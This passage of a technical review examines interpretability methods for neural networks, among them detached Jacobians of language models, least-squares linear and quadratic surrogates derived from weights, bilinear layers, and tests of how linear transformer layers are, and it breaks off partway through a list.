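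RMSNorm shows how large the difference can be. For h = (3, 4), the denominator is 3.54 and the output is (0.85, 1.13). The frozen map always divides by 3.54, so it gives the right output at h. If both entries of h increase by 10%, the denominator does too and the true output stays the same, but the frozen map predicts a 10% increase. The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts no change, but for the same reason, multiplying it by h gives zero instead of the output.

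Ali and colleagues proved a general version of this for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. If each input is scored by multiplying it by its gradient, the layer multiplies the total score by ε/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the layer's input and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The total therefore almost vanishes. Treating LayerNorm's denominator as a constant prevents this.

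But the frozen map loses information about how the model chose its attention weights. Ali and colleagues note that once these weights are constant, the queries have no connection to the output and receive a score of zero. Suppose the last token of a prompt causes the model to attend to the word "bridge". The frozen map attributes the vector that attention copies from "bridge" to that word, but attributes nothing to the last token for directing attention there.

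Golden warns that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different even a short distance from the chosen input. He adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are sequences of tokens and never fall between two embeddings. This addresses tiny changes to embeddings, but most questions about a prompt involve another prompt. For example, a natural way to find out why a model continues a sentence about Marin in one way is to replace "Marin" with another place and compare. The replacement changes the gates, normalisation factors and attention weights, and the matrices from the first prompt don't determine their new values.

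### Golden's results on language models

The first version of the paper tested Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2, up to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Golden reported relative errors of about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. The final version used 64-bit numbers on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which reduced the error to about 10⁻¹⁴. In both versions, reconstructions from the ordinary Jacobian were far from the true output.

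The error shrinks at higher numerical precision, so it is almost certainly rounding error. This confirms that the code freezes the right factors. The match follows from the algebra and would be just as exact for a model with random weights, so it isn't evidence about what the models have learned.

Golden computed the singular value decomposition of each matrix, J⁺ᵢ = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are input directions. The matrix maps each one to an output direction, the matching column of U, scaled by a singular value from Σ. A few singular values were much larger than the rest. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, although these matrices have thousands of rows.

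He concluded that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the computation. That is likely but doesn't follow from the stable rank alone, because a singular vector's contribution to the output also depends on how closely the token's embedding lines up with it. If an embedding is nearly perpendicular to the first right singular vector, the components with smaller singular values may supply most of the output. One could check by keeping only the components with the largest few singular values and measuring the output error.

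Golden translated the singular vectors into words. He decoded the left singular vectors with the model's unembedding matrix, which converts output embeddings into token scores, and the right singular vectors by finding the tokens with the most similar embeddings. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The left singular vectors decoded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The right singular vectors decoded to words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it.

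The same method works on the output of any layer, since every intermediate state also has a frozen map. In Qwen 3 14B, the vectors from early layers decoded to unintelligible fragments. Words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" appeared clearly by layer 25, and the predicted word, "only", was prominent in later layers. The stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer fell steadily with depth in Llama 3.2 3B.

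Some of the readings are generous. Among the words for the last layer shown are Kuwait, Nile, Edmonton, Saskatchewan and Tulsa, which Golden describes as places with notable bridges. Almost any list of place names would fit that description. He also compared Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen 3 4B on the 100 phrases and sorted the results into patterns:

- In 21 phrases, the first left singular vector of both models held common words that could come next, such as "the" and "a" after "To see".
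- In 14 phrases, Llama's later vectors held more abstract words than Qwen's.
- In 38 phrases, Qwen's later vectors included related words in other languages. For "The broken", they included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window.
- In 33 phrases, Qwen's vectors contained fragments of words.

Golden takes the first pattern as support for the hypothesis that the dominant direction in a transformer sets up a likely, grammatical continuation. He found the pattern in about a fifth of the phrases, which seems too few to support a general principle. The Chinese words are better evidence that the vectors carry meaning, because they don't appear in the prompt and are unlikely continuations of it.

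The computation is practical only for short texts. It took about 10 seconds for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. An approximate method that finds only the largest singular vectors handled prompts of up to 100 tokens. When Golden computed a single vector per token on an 80 GB GPU, the limit rose to just over 400 tokens.

### Different frozen maps for the same output

SwiGLU multiplies two factors that both depend on the input. Golden freezes SiLU(Wx) and lets Vx vary, but one could instead freeze Vx and let SiLU(Wx) vary. The smallest example is f(x₁, x₂) = SiLU(x₁)·x₂, which equals 1.462 at (1, 2). The half rule in the table freezes the sigmoid and splits credit equally between the two factors.

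| Method | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze SiLU(x₁) | 0 | 0.731 | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| Freeze σ(x₁) and x₂ | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 |
| Half rule | 0.731 | 0.366 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| Ordinary derivative | 1.855 | 0.731 | 1.855 | 1.462 | 3.317 |

The first three methods reproduce the output exactly but differ completely on which input produced it. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.188. The ordinary derivative predicts an increase of 0.186, while the frozen maps predict 0, 0.146 and 0.073.

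Researchers use different rules. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the half rule for gated layers, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to models that include Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Freezing only the sigmoid and letting both factors vary would give each factor the full credit of 1.462, so the total would be twice the output. The half rule corrects the total by halving the gradient, but the equal split is a convention and doesn't measure how much each factor matters.

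*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compared such rules on LSTMs, which are networks that read a sequence step by step and use gates to control their memory. On standard LSTMs, the best explanations came from giving all the credit to the signal and none to its gate, which corresponds to Golden's choice. In an LSTM that the researchers had adapted for this kind of explanation, giving the gate some of the credit detected relevant events earlier in time. The better rule therefore depended on the network, although every rule accounted for the same output.

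The freedom is much greater than a choice between two factors. The embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 entries, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million. Reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 equations on all the matrices together. For a single token, one can even write down an exact map without looking inside the model:

J = y∗x∗ᵀ/‖x∗‖²

Multiplying this matrix by x∗ gives y∗. The matrix has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its left singular vector points along y∗, which decodes to the words the model predicts, and its right singular vector points along x∗, which decodes to the input token. A similar construction works for several tokens if each supplies a fixed share of the output.

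This trivial map is therefore exact and low-rank, and its main singular vectors decode to the prompt and the prediction. These are three of the properties that make the detached Jacobian look informative, but they can't show how the model computes its answer. Any case for the detached Jacobian's explanatory value has to rest on how it differs from the trivial map. The detached Jacobian comes from the model's weights, and its second and third singular vectors contain words that the trivial map can't supply.

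### Testing the singular vectors

Golden uses steering as evidence that the detached Jacobian captures meaning. He computed the matrix at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated phrase, and mixed the result into the hidden state for that phrase. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B generated text about a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B described a made-up Broadway show about the bridge.

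In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Golden attributes the success of steering to the exactness of the matrices. But steering multiplies a matrix from one prompt by the embeddings of another, and the matrix is exact only for its own prompt. A simpler explanation is that one singular value dominates, so the matrix turns almost any input into a multiple of the same left singular vector. The method would then amount to adding a fixed "bridge" vector to the hidden state, which is how researchers usually steer models. The experiment has only three examples and no comparison with ordinary steering, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

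A better test would remove the part of an embedding that lies along a right singular vector, run the original model with all its gates free to change, and check whether the output changes along the matching left singular vector by the predicted amount. Removing parts of the same size along random directions would provide a baseline. The decoded words should also stay much the same under the half rule. If they don't, they may reflect the choice of which factor to freeze. Someone who doesn't know the prompt should be able to match the words to it, which would guard against reading too much into them.

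Frozen maps have passed a test of this kind for whole layers, though not for singular vectors. Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences in which a model must name the recipient of an object, with the two people's names swapped in the second sentence of each pair. They measured the effect of copying a layer's output from one sentence into the other, then estimated the same effects from gradients, with and without freezing. For the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.956 with freezing and 0.006 without. Freezing also improved the estimates in the other seven models, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

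The ordinary gradient does worse at predicting an intervention because it is reliable only for small changes, and swapping names is a large one. For example, SiLU has a slope of zero at about x = −1.28, so the tangent there predicts that changing x will have no effect. Moving x from −1.28 to 1 actually raises the output by 1.01. The frozen gate predicts a rise of 0.50, which is in the right direction but half the true value. Predictions with errors like this can still correlate highly with the true effects, because correlation depends on the relative sizes of the predictions and not on their overall scale.

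The evidence from other tasks is less favourable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used frozen gradients to choose the attention heads and feedforward layers that matter for a task, then removed them from the model. On average, the task's dependence on these components scored 0.11, compared with 0.56 for components chosen with integrated gradients, which average ordinary gradients along a path between two inputs. Part of the difference may be because the methods selected different numbers of components. They also selected different types of components, in different layers, so neither selection can simply be called the mechanism for the task.

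Some researchers therefore use frozen maps only to find candidates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses them to rank neurons, checks the ranking against integrated gradients in case freezing has biased it, and then tests the neurons with interventions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small groups of neurons that represent intermediate steps, such as which state a city is in, and changed the model's answer by steering them. Similar results for the singular vectors would be much stronger evidence than a list of related words.

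### Uses in biology

In biology, researchers can use simulated data to compare a network's matrices with a known answer. *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (Golden, Sandler and York, 2025) describes two applications at the research company Arcadia Science. Both use networks without biases and with ReLU or leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The ordinary Jacobian of these networks is already exact throughout each region, so no factor needs freezing.

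One application explains UMAP, a method that places cells with similar gene activity close together on a map. Biologists usually interpret a finished map by comparing gene activity between its clusters. Golden and colleagues trained a network to compute each cell's position and used the network's Jacobian to calculate how much each gene contributed to that position. They could then average the contributions over all cells of one type.

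The other application predicts a trait from an organism's genes. In simulated data, averaging the Jacobian over the test examples accurately recovered the separate effect of each gene. To find epistasis, where genes modify each other's effects, the researchers averaged the Jacobian over each combination of two genes' variants. This accurately recovered the interactions for traits with different genetic structures and noise levels. It is better evidence than decoded words because the simulation fixed the right answers in advance. Results for real traits can't be checked this way, and the finding doesn't apply to frozen SiLU gates or attention.

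Removing the biases restricts what a network can compute. Doubling every input to a ReLU network without biases exactly doubles its output, so a cell with twice the activity in every gene must lie twice as far from the centre of the map. Golden and colleagues say that removing the biases does not reduce performance, which may be true of their data.

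## Computing the best-fitting linear and quadratic maps from the weights

A frozen map matches a network exactly at one input but can be badly wrong at the next. The least-squares surrogate minimizes the average squared error across inputs, though it rarely matches the network exactly. Researchers usually find it by running many inputs through the network and fitting a linear regression to the outputs. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) calculated it directly from the weights. Their formulas apply to networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian (normally distributed) inputs.

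The inputs are modeled as Gaussian so that the fitted maps reflect the network rather than the quirks of a dataset. Of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about the inputs beyond these two properties.

### Deriving the linear map

The network computes f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the activation function. Let the inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Linear regression then gives the surrogate Bx + c, where

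- B = Cov(f, x)Σ⁻¹
- c = E[f] − Bμ

We need only E[f] and Cov(f, x), where E denotes an average over the inputs and Cov(f, x) is the matrix of covariances between outputs and inputs.

The inputs to the hidden neurons are y = W₁x + b₁. A linear function of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so each yᵢ is Gaussian, and its mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ follow from μ, Σ and the weights. To find E[f], we only have to average φ over a one-dimensional Gaussian for each neuron.

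The covariance looks harder because it involves a neuron's output and a network input together. Stein's lemma reduces it to another one-dimensional average. If z is standard normal with density p(z), then p′(z) = −z·p(z). Integrating by parts gives, for any reasonably smooth function g,

E[z·g(z)] = E[g′(z)]

Rescaling z to yᵢ gives Cov(φ(yᵢ), yᵢ) = sᵢ²·E[φ′(yᵢ)]. We can also split any input xⱼ into a multiple of yᵢ, with coefficient Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ)/sᵢ², and a remainder that is independent of yᵢ. The remainder has no covariance with φ(yᵢ), so

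Cov(φ(yᵢ), xⱼ) = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ)·E[φ′(yᵢ)]

(The paper prints E[φ(yᵢ)xⱼ] on the left-hand side, which is right only when xⱼ has a mean of zero.) For the whole network this becomes Cov(f, x) = W₂D̄W₁Σ, where D̄ is a diagonal matrix of the average derivatives E[φ′(yᵢ)]. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ cancels Σ and leaves

B = W₂D̄W₁

Within one linear region of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the exact map has the matrix W₂D₁W₁, where D₁ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The least-squares surrogate has the matrix B = W₂D̄W₁, where each diagonal entry of D̄ is the fraction of inputs on which that neuron is active. B is therefore the average of the regions' Jacobians, weighted by how often inputs fall in each region.

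For ReLU and GELU, both averages have closed forms. In the table, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's input, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function used in GELU, and r = √(1 + s²).

| Activation | Average output E[φ(y)] | Average derivative E[φ′(y)] |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | m·Φ(m/s) + s·p(m/s) | Φ(m/s) |
| GELU | m·Φ(m/r) + (s²/r)·p(m/r) | Φ(m/r) + (m/r³)·p(m/r) |

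For example, a ReLU neuron whose input has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is active on 84% of inputs, so its entry in D̄ is 0.84. GELU's average derivative differs slightly from the average of its gate, because it also includes how the gate changes with the input. Other activation functions, such as SiLU, need numerical integration, but this is quick in one dimension.

### What the average loses

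For a single standard normal input x, ReLU(x) has an average derivative of 0.5 and an average output of 0.399, so its linear surrogate is 0.5x + 0.399. The variance of ReLU(x) is 0.341 and the variance of 0.5x is 0.25, so R² is 0.73. For GELU, the surrogate is 0.5x + 0.282, with an R² of 0.72.

Adding two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), gives the absolute value of x. Each gate is open on half of the inputs, so the slope is 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−1) = 0, and the surrogate is a constant with an R² of 0. Subtracting the second neuron from the first instead gives x, for which the surrogate is exact. A line reproduces 73% of the variance of each neuron in both networks.

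A network's R² therefore depends on how the output weights combine the neurons' errors, and it can be anywhere from 0 to 1 whatever the R² of the individual neurons. The surrogate's coefficients can be computed one neuron at a time, but computing its R² from the weights also requires the covariance between every pair of neurons.

The absolute value is an extreme case because its two gates always have opposite settings. Replacing each gate with 0.5 preserves how often the gate opens but discards the information about which inputs open it. If a network depends mostly on that information, its linear surrogate will be poor.

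### Adding quadratic terms

A quadratic surrogate includes products of pairs of inputs as well as the inputs themselves. Belrose and Rigg treat each product as an additional feature and apply linear regression to the longer list. For inputs from a single Gaussian, the result is the original network with each neuron's activation function replaced by a parabola:

φ(y) ≈ E[φ(y)] + E[φ′(y)]·(y − m) + ½E[φ″(y)]·((y − m)² − s²)

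This resembles a Taylor expansion, except that it averages the derivatives over the inputs and subtracts s² to keep the mean correct. It contains the first three terms of the Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the Gaussian. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the same series and note that cutting it off at a given degree gives the best approximation of that degree. The software package nn2poly, from IBiDat, instead uses ordinary Taylor expansions of the activation functions to convert trained networks into polynomials. A Taylor expansion matches a function near one point and may be inaccurate on average. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, where its slope jumps.

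The average second derivative of ReLU still exists and equals the probability density of y at zero, p(m/s)/s. Neurons whose inputs often lie near zero therefore add the most curvature, and neurons that are almost always on or off add hardly any.

For a standard normal input, the quadratic surrogate of ReLU is 0.199x² + 0.5x + 0.199.

| Function | Linear R² | Quadratic R² |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0.73 | 0.97 |
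| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0 | 0.88 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 1 |

A formula in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) confirms the first row. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the average product of their ReLUs is 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) plus smaller terms. The coefficients of ρ and ρ², 0.25 and 0.080, are the variances that the linear and quadratic terms reproduce. Together they make up 97% of the ReLU's total variance of 0.341.

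The quadratic surrogate is less reliable for extreme inputs. At x = −5, where ReLU is 0, it gives 2.7 and the linear surrogate gives −2.1. Inputs this extreme almost never occur under the assumed Gaussian, so they barely affect R², but real data may contain more of them.

For each output of the network, the quadratic terms form an expression xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix with one row and column per input. Its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ turn the expression into a sum of squares:

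xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern of inputs, which we can display as a picture if the inputs are pixels. Its eigenvalue determines how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the output. An input and its negative have the same effect, since the expression squares the input's dot product with each eigenvector.

### Gated linear units

A neuron in a gated linear unit computes φ(y)·z, where y = w·x + b and z = v·x + d are different linear functions of the input. Stein's lemma also holds for functions of several Gaussian variables, and it makes the least-squares slope equal to the average gradient. By the product rule, this is

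E[φ(y)]·v + E[φ′(y)z]·w

The first term holds the gate fixed at its average value. It equals the term that Golden's detached Jacobian keeps, averaged over all inputs. The second term accounts for changes in the gate, which the detached Jacobian leaves out.

To derive the slope from covariances, or to fit a quadratic surrogate, one needs averages such as E[φ(y)·z·xⱼ], in which one Gaussian variable passes through a nonlinear function and two others multiply it. Write the general case as E[g(y)u₁u₂], and split each factor into a part that depends on y and a remainder that doesn't:

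uᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢy + εᵢ

The remainders have mean zero and are independent of y. When we multiply out u₁u₂, the terms with a single remainder average to zero, but ε₁ε₂ leaves the covariance of the two remainders. The result is

E[g(y)u₁u₂] = β₁β₂E[g(y)y²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)E[g(y)y] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂))E[g(y)]

where Cov(ε₁, ε₂) = Cov(u₁, u₂) − Cov(y, u₁)Cov(y, u₂)/Var(y). All the averages on the right involve only y. Belrose and Rigg print α₁α₂·Cov(ε₁, ε₂) for the last coefficient, a product where there should be a sum. This is evidently a misprint, because their general proof gives the sum. A simple check is to set g = 1 and let u₁ and u₂ be the same standard normal variable, independent of y. The true average of u₁u₂ is 1, and the printed formula gives 0.

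Their theorem extends this splitting to any number of factors, which makes surrogates of higher degree possible in principle.

For a gated unit, the quadratic terms can explain far more of the output's variance than the linear ones. For example, when x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, the best linear surrogate for SiLU(x₁)·x₂ is 0.207x₂, with an R² of only 0.12. The best quadratic surrogate is (0.5x₁ + 0.207)·x₂, with an R² of 0.82. The factor in parentheses is the least-squares line for SiLU, so in this case the best quadratic map is the gated unit with SiLU replaced by that line.

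### Mixtures and the cost of quadratic fits

Real inputs often form clusters, such as the ten digits in MNIST. Belrose and Rigg represent such inputs with a Gaussian mixture, which has a separate mean and covariance for each class. The covariance between outputs and inputs is then the average covariance within the classes plus the covariance between the class means. We can calculate both parts with the formulas for a single Gaussian.

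But average openness no longer determines the slope. Suppose half the inputs to a ReLU lie close to −1 and the other half close to 3. The gate is open on half of the inputs, but the least-squares line has to pass near (−1, 0) and (3, 3), so its slope is about 0.75, not 0.5.

Computing the linear surrogate for a mixture still takes little time and memory, but the quadratic one takes a lot of both. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which give 784 × 785/2 = 307,720 products of two pixels. Linear regression on these features requires their covariance matrix, which has about 95 billion entries and would take up about 380 GB at 32-bit precision, more than a high-end GPU can hold. The time to solve the regression grows with the sixth power of the number of pixels.

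Belrose and Rigg avoided the matrix by starting from a quadratic surrogate for standard normal inputs, where the products of pixels are uncorrelated and the matrix is diagonal. They then fine-tuned the coefficients by gradient descent on artificial digits drawn from the mixture. The squared error has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so gradient descent should get close to the best quadratic map, although it left visible noise in their results. Their MNIST quadratic maps are therefore partly fitted to sampled outputs, not computed from the weights alone.

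### The MNIST experiments

Belrose and Rigg tested whether networks learn simple functions before more complicated ones. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify MNIST digits and saved copies of it during training. For each copy, they fitted linear and quadratic surrogates and measured the fraction of variance unexplained.

The linear surrogate began to fit the network much less well between 500 and 1,000 training steps, and its fit kept worsening until about 4,000 steps. The quadratic surrogate's error stayed nearly constant over the same period. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network was learning to use quadratic features at this stage. Both surrogates fitted better over the first few hundred steps, although their hypothesis predicted that the linear fit would be best at the start and get steadily worse. This improvement disappeared when they measured KL divergence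 instead.

At the end of training, the quadratic surrogates still explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial digits drawn from the mixture. The figure for real MNIST images may well be similar, since people find it hard to tell samples from such a mixture from real digits, but a classifier could respond to differences that people don't notice.

Belrose and Rigg also followed how the pictures changed during an extra-long training run, plotting the coefficients of the linear surrogate for the digit 3 and the top eigenvector of the quadratic one. Both began as noise and gradually came to look like a 3, though the linear picture did so earlier. They were clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. After that, the network started to overfit and the pictures deteriorated.

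The researchers then tested whether the original ReLU network uses the directions that the linear surrogate found. The singular value decomposition of the surrogate's matrix gives ten input directions, ordered by strength. They removed the strongest directions from every test image and ran the original network on what was left. Removing four directions reduced its accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits. Since each image has 784 dimensions, the network depended on a very small part of the image.

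Removing all ten directions has to reduce the linear surrogate to chance, because its output no longer depends on the image. The ReLU network also failed, which is informative because a high R² alone would not guarantee it. It is less clear that the directions are specific to this network, since Eshbaugh found that a linear surrogate of a well-trained network is almost the same as a linear regression on the data. Removing directions taken from a linear classifier trained on the labels might reduce the network's accuracy as much, and comparing the two would show whether analyzing the network had added anything.

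MNIST is also an easy test because linear models can solve it, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) note in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. On SVHN, a harder dataset of photographed house numbers, they found that a linear model reached only 23% accuracy, compared with about 86% for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Any linear surrogate of that ReLU network would therefore miss most of what makes it accurate.

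### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer, Wx ⊙ Vx, has no activation function. Each of its hidden neurons multiplies two linear functions of the input, which we can rewrite as

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

A bilinear layer's output is exactly quadratic in its input, so finding the quadratic map requires no fitting or Gaussian assumption. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed building networks from these layers for that reason. A linear surrogate can still fail completely. For example, the least-squares linear fit to x₁x₂ has zero slope in both inputs when they are independent standard normals.

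Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed such layers with eigenvectors. They choose an output direction, such as the score for one digit, and add up the neurons' matrices wvᵀ in proportion to their effect on it. They then average the resulting matrix with its transpose, which makes it symmetric without changing the output. For x₁x₂ the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the decomposition is

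x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The two squares cancel if only one of the inputs is present, but the positive square is larger if both are present with the same sign. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign is therefore typical of a layer that detects when two features occur together.

Pearce and colleagues found such a pair of eigenvectors in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature became active after negations such as "not" and made positive words more likely when the context suggested negative ones. Its largest eigenvalues by magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66. A surrogate with only these two eigenvectors correlated with the feature's activity at 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but the pattern seems to be common. In three language models, surrogates built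 from two eigenvectors correlated above 0.75 with the activity of most output features on inputs where those features were active.

In image classifiers, the top eigenvectors looked like strokes of particular digits or edges of clothing. Keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy on MNIST by about 0.01%, and the top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers also trained a bilinear network on a task with a known answer, in which an image counted as "true" if it resembled either a chosen picture of a 1 or its negative. The analysis found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the chosen picture. This is a good test because it doesn't rely on someone finding a picture meaningful, but the task suits a quadratic layer unusually well, since a squared match is the same for a picture and its negative.

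The method starts from an output direction. In a shallow classifier, the class scores provide one. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took directions from sparse autoencoders, which they had to train on data, so their analysis of language models depends on data as well as the weights.

Each bilinear layer in a stack doubles the polynomial's degree, so L layers can produce terms of degree 2ᴸ. But Dooms and colleagues found that the first two layers of a three-layer network for SVHN were mostly linear. They had appended a constant 1 to the input, which allows a bilinear layer to compute linear terms too, and multiplications by this constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices in those two layers. They could also remove about 70% of the network's internal dimensions with no loss of accuracy. They describe its accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but their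 ReLU networks scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher at every depth they tested.

Leaving out the activation function appears to make language models only slightly worse. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers matched SwiGLU when trained for the same time and were marginally worse when trained on the same amount of data. The blog post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* found almost no difference between the two in models of about 500 million parameters. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), however, says that bilinear layers perform worse in some settings and proposes a modified activation function to close the gap.

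Most existing language models have curved gates, so these methods don't apply to them directly. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) suggests converting these models, and reports that TinyLlama-1.1B can be fine-tuned into a bilinear version. Each feedforward layer of the new model is exactly quadratic, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new model is a surrogate for the old one only if the two have similar hidden states, which similar performance wouldn't establish.

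### Deeper networks and transformers

The Gaussian formulas cover only one hidden layer because that layer's outputs are no longer Gaussian. A ReLU's output, for instance, is never negative. Wu and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, deal with this by tracking cumulants, which are statistics that begin with the mean and covariance and continue with measures of how far a distribution is from Gaussian. They update the cumulants at each weight matrix and activation function, up to the network's output.

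The researchers aimed to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers and random weights, their estimates were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The method could also produce linear surrogates, because its estimates are differentiable and the derivative of the average output with respect to the mean of Gaussian inputs is exactly the least-squares slope. But training introduces structure that random weights lack, and the results for random networks don't show how accurate the approximation would be for trained ones.

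A feedforward layer in a transformer has only one hidden layer, so the formulas would apply to it directly if its inputs were Gaussian. The inputs aren't Gaussian, because a few tokens and directions in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Researchers have instead fitted polynomials to recorded activations, and quadratic terms have helped much less than on MNIST. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) added a quadratic term to the best linear map for each of 36 feedforward layers in three small language models. The median gain in R² was below 0.01, and the largest was 0.13. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the error left by a linear map in GPT-2 Small. On the tokens with the largest remaining errors, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11.

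Neither study fitted a full quadratic surrogate. Whipp limited the quadratic term to rank 16, and Balogh first reduced the 768 inputs to the 50 directions with the most variance. A feedforward layer has thousands of neurons, each of which can curve along its own direction, so surrogates with these restrictions could miss a good part of the quadratic structure. Replacing every neuron's activation function with its own parabola would remove the restrictions and take little compute. One could fit the parabolas under a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the recorded activations, then measure their R² on the recorded activations themselves.

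## How nearly linear trained transformer layers are

A nonlinear function can behave almost linearly over the inputs it usually receives. To test whether trained transformer layers do this, researchers record a model's hidden states and fit a linear surrogate to them by least squares. They then measure either the surrogate's R² or how much worse the model performs when the surrogate replaces the original layer. These two measures often lead to different conclusions about how linear a layer is.

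### The 0.99 score between successive blocks

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the residual stream before and after each block in models that included GPT-2, Llama, OPT and BLOOM. Let X hold the states that enter a block, with one row per token, and let Y hold the states that leave it. The researchers centred both, scaled each to a total squared length of 1, and computed

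linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices A. This is the R² of the least-squares surrogate on the tokens used to fit it. The scores were about 0.99, but they fell considerably when the researchers scored only what each block adds to the stream.

The residual connection accounts for the difference. Suppose a block turns h into h + u, where the update u is uncorrelated with h and has a tenth of its norm. If h has variance 1, the output has variance 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. A surrogate that copies h omits u, so it leaves about 1% of the output variance unexplained (0.01/1.01). The table gives R² for this surrogate and for one that also reproduces half the variance of the update.

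| Norm of update relative to stream | Copy the input | Also reproduce half the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 0.959 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

A block that makes small updates therefore scores at least 0.99 however nonlinear it is. Razzhigaev and colleagues partly share this explanation, since they found that blocks add little to the stream compared with its size. Small updates still matter because they add up over dozens of blocks and the model's predictions depend on them. In some blocks of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens also had far larger errors than the rest, and the researchers suggest that these rare tokens strongly influence the model's behaviour.

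In training experiments on small models, a penalty that made successive states point in more similar directions also made the updates less linear, which shows that similar states and linear updates are separate properties. Fine-tuning raised the updates' linearity score in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382.

High scores can also come from having too few tokens. In *MLLM-Microscope*, Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026) applied the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that process both images and text, and reported almost perfect linearity with and without the residual part. They used 1,563 text tokens, each with 4,096 numbers. A linear map has 4,096 coefficients for each output, enough to fit 1,563 tokens exactly even if the outputs are random. Their 21,964 image tokens largely avoid this problem, but their printed formula for the score without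 the residual part has another flaw. It minimizes ‖XA − (Y − X)‖² over all matrices A. This equals ‖X(A + I) − Y‖², and since A + I can also be any matrix, the minimum is the same as in the ordinary score. Unless their code rescales Y − X first, the two scores are identical and the second does not separately measure how linear the updates are.

### Replacing one feedforward layer at a time

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, kept the residual connection and replaced only the feedforward layer inside a block, so a surrogate gets no credit for copying the stream. He tested two GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with between 162 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each layer, he followed three steps:

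1. Run 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and record the feedforward layer's inputs, after normalisation, and its outputs.
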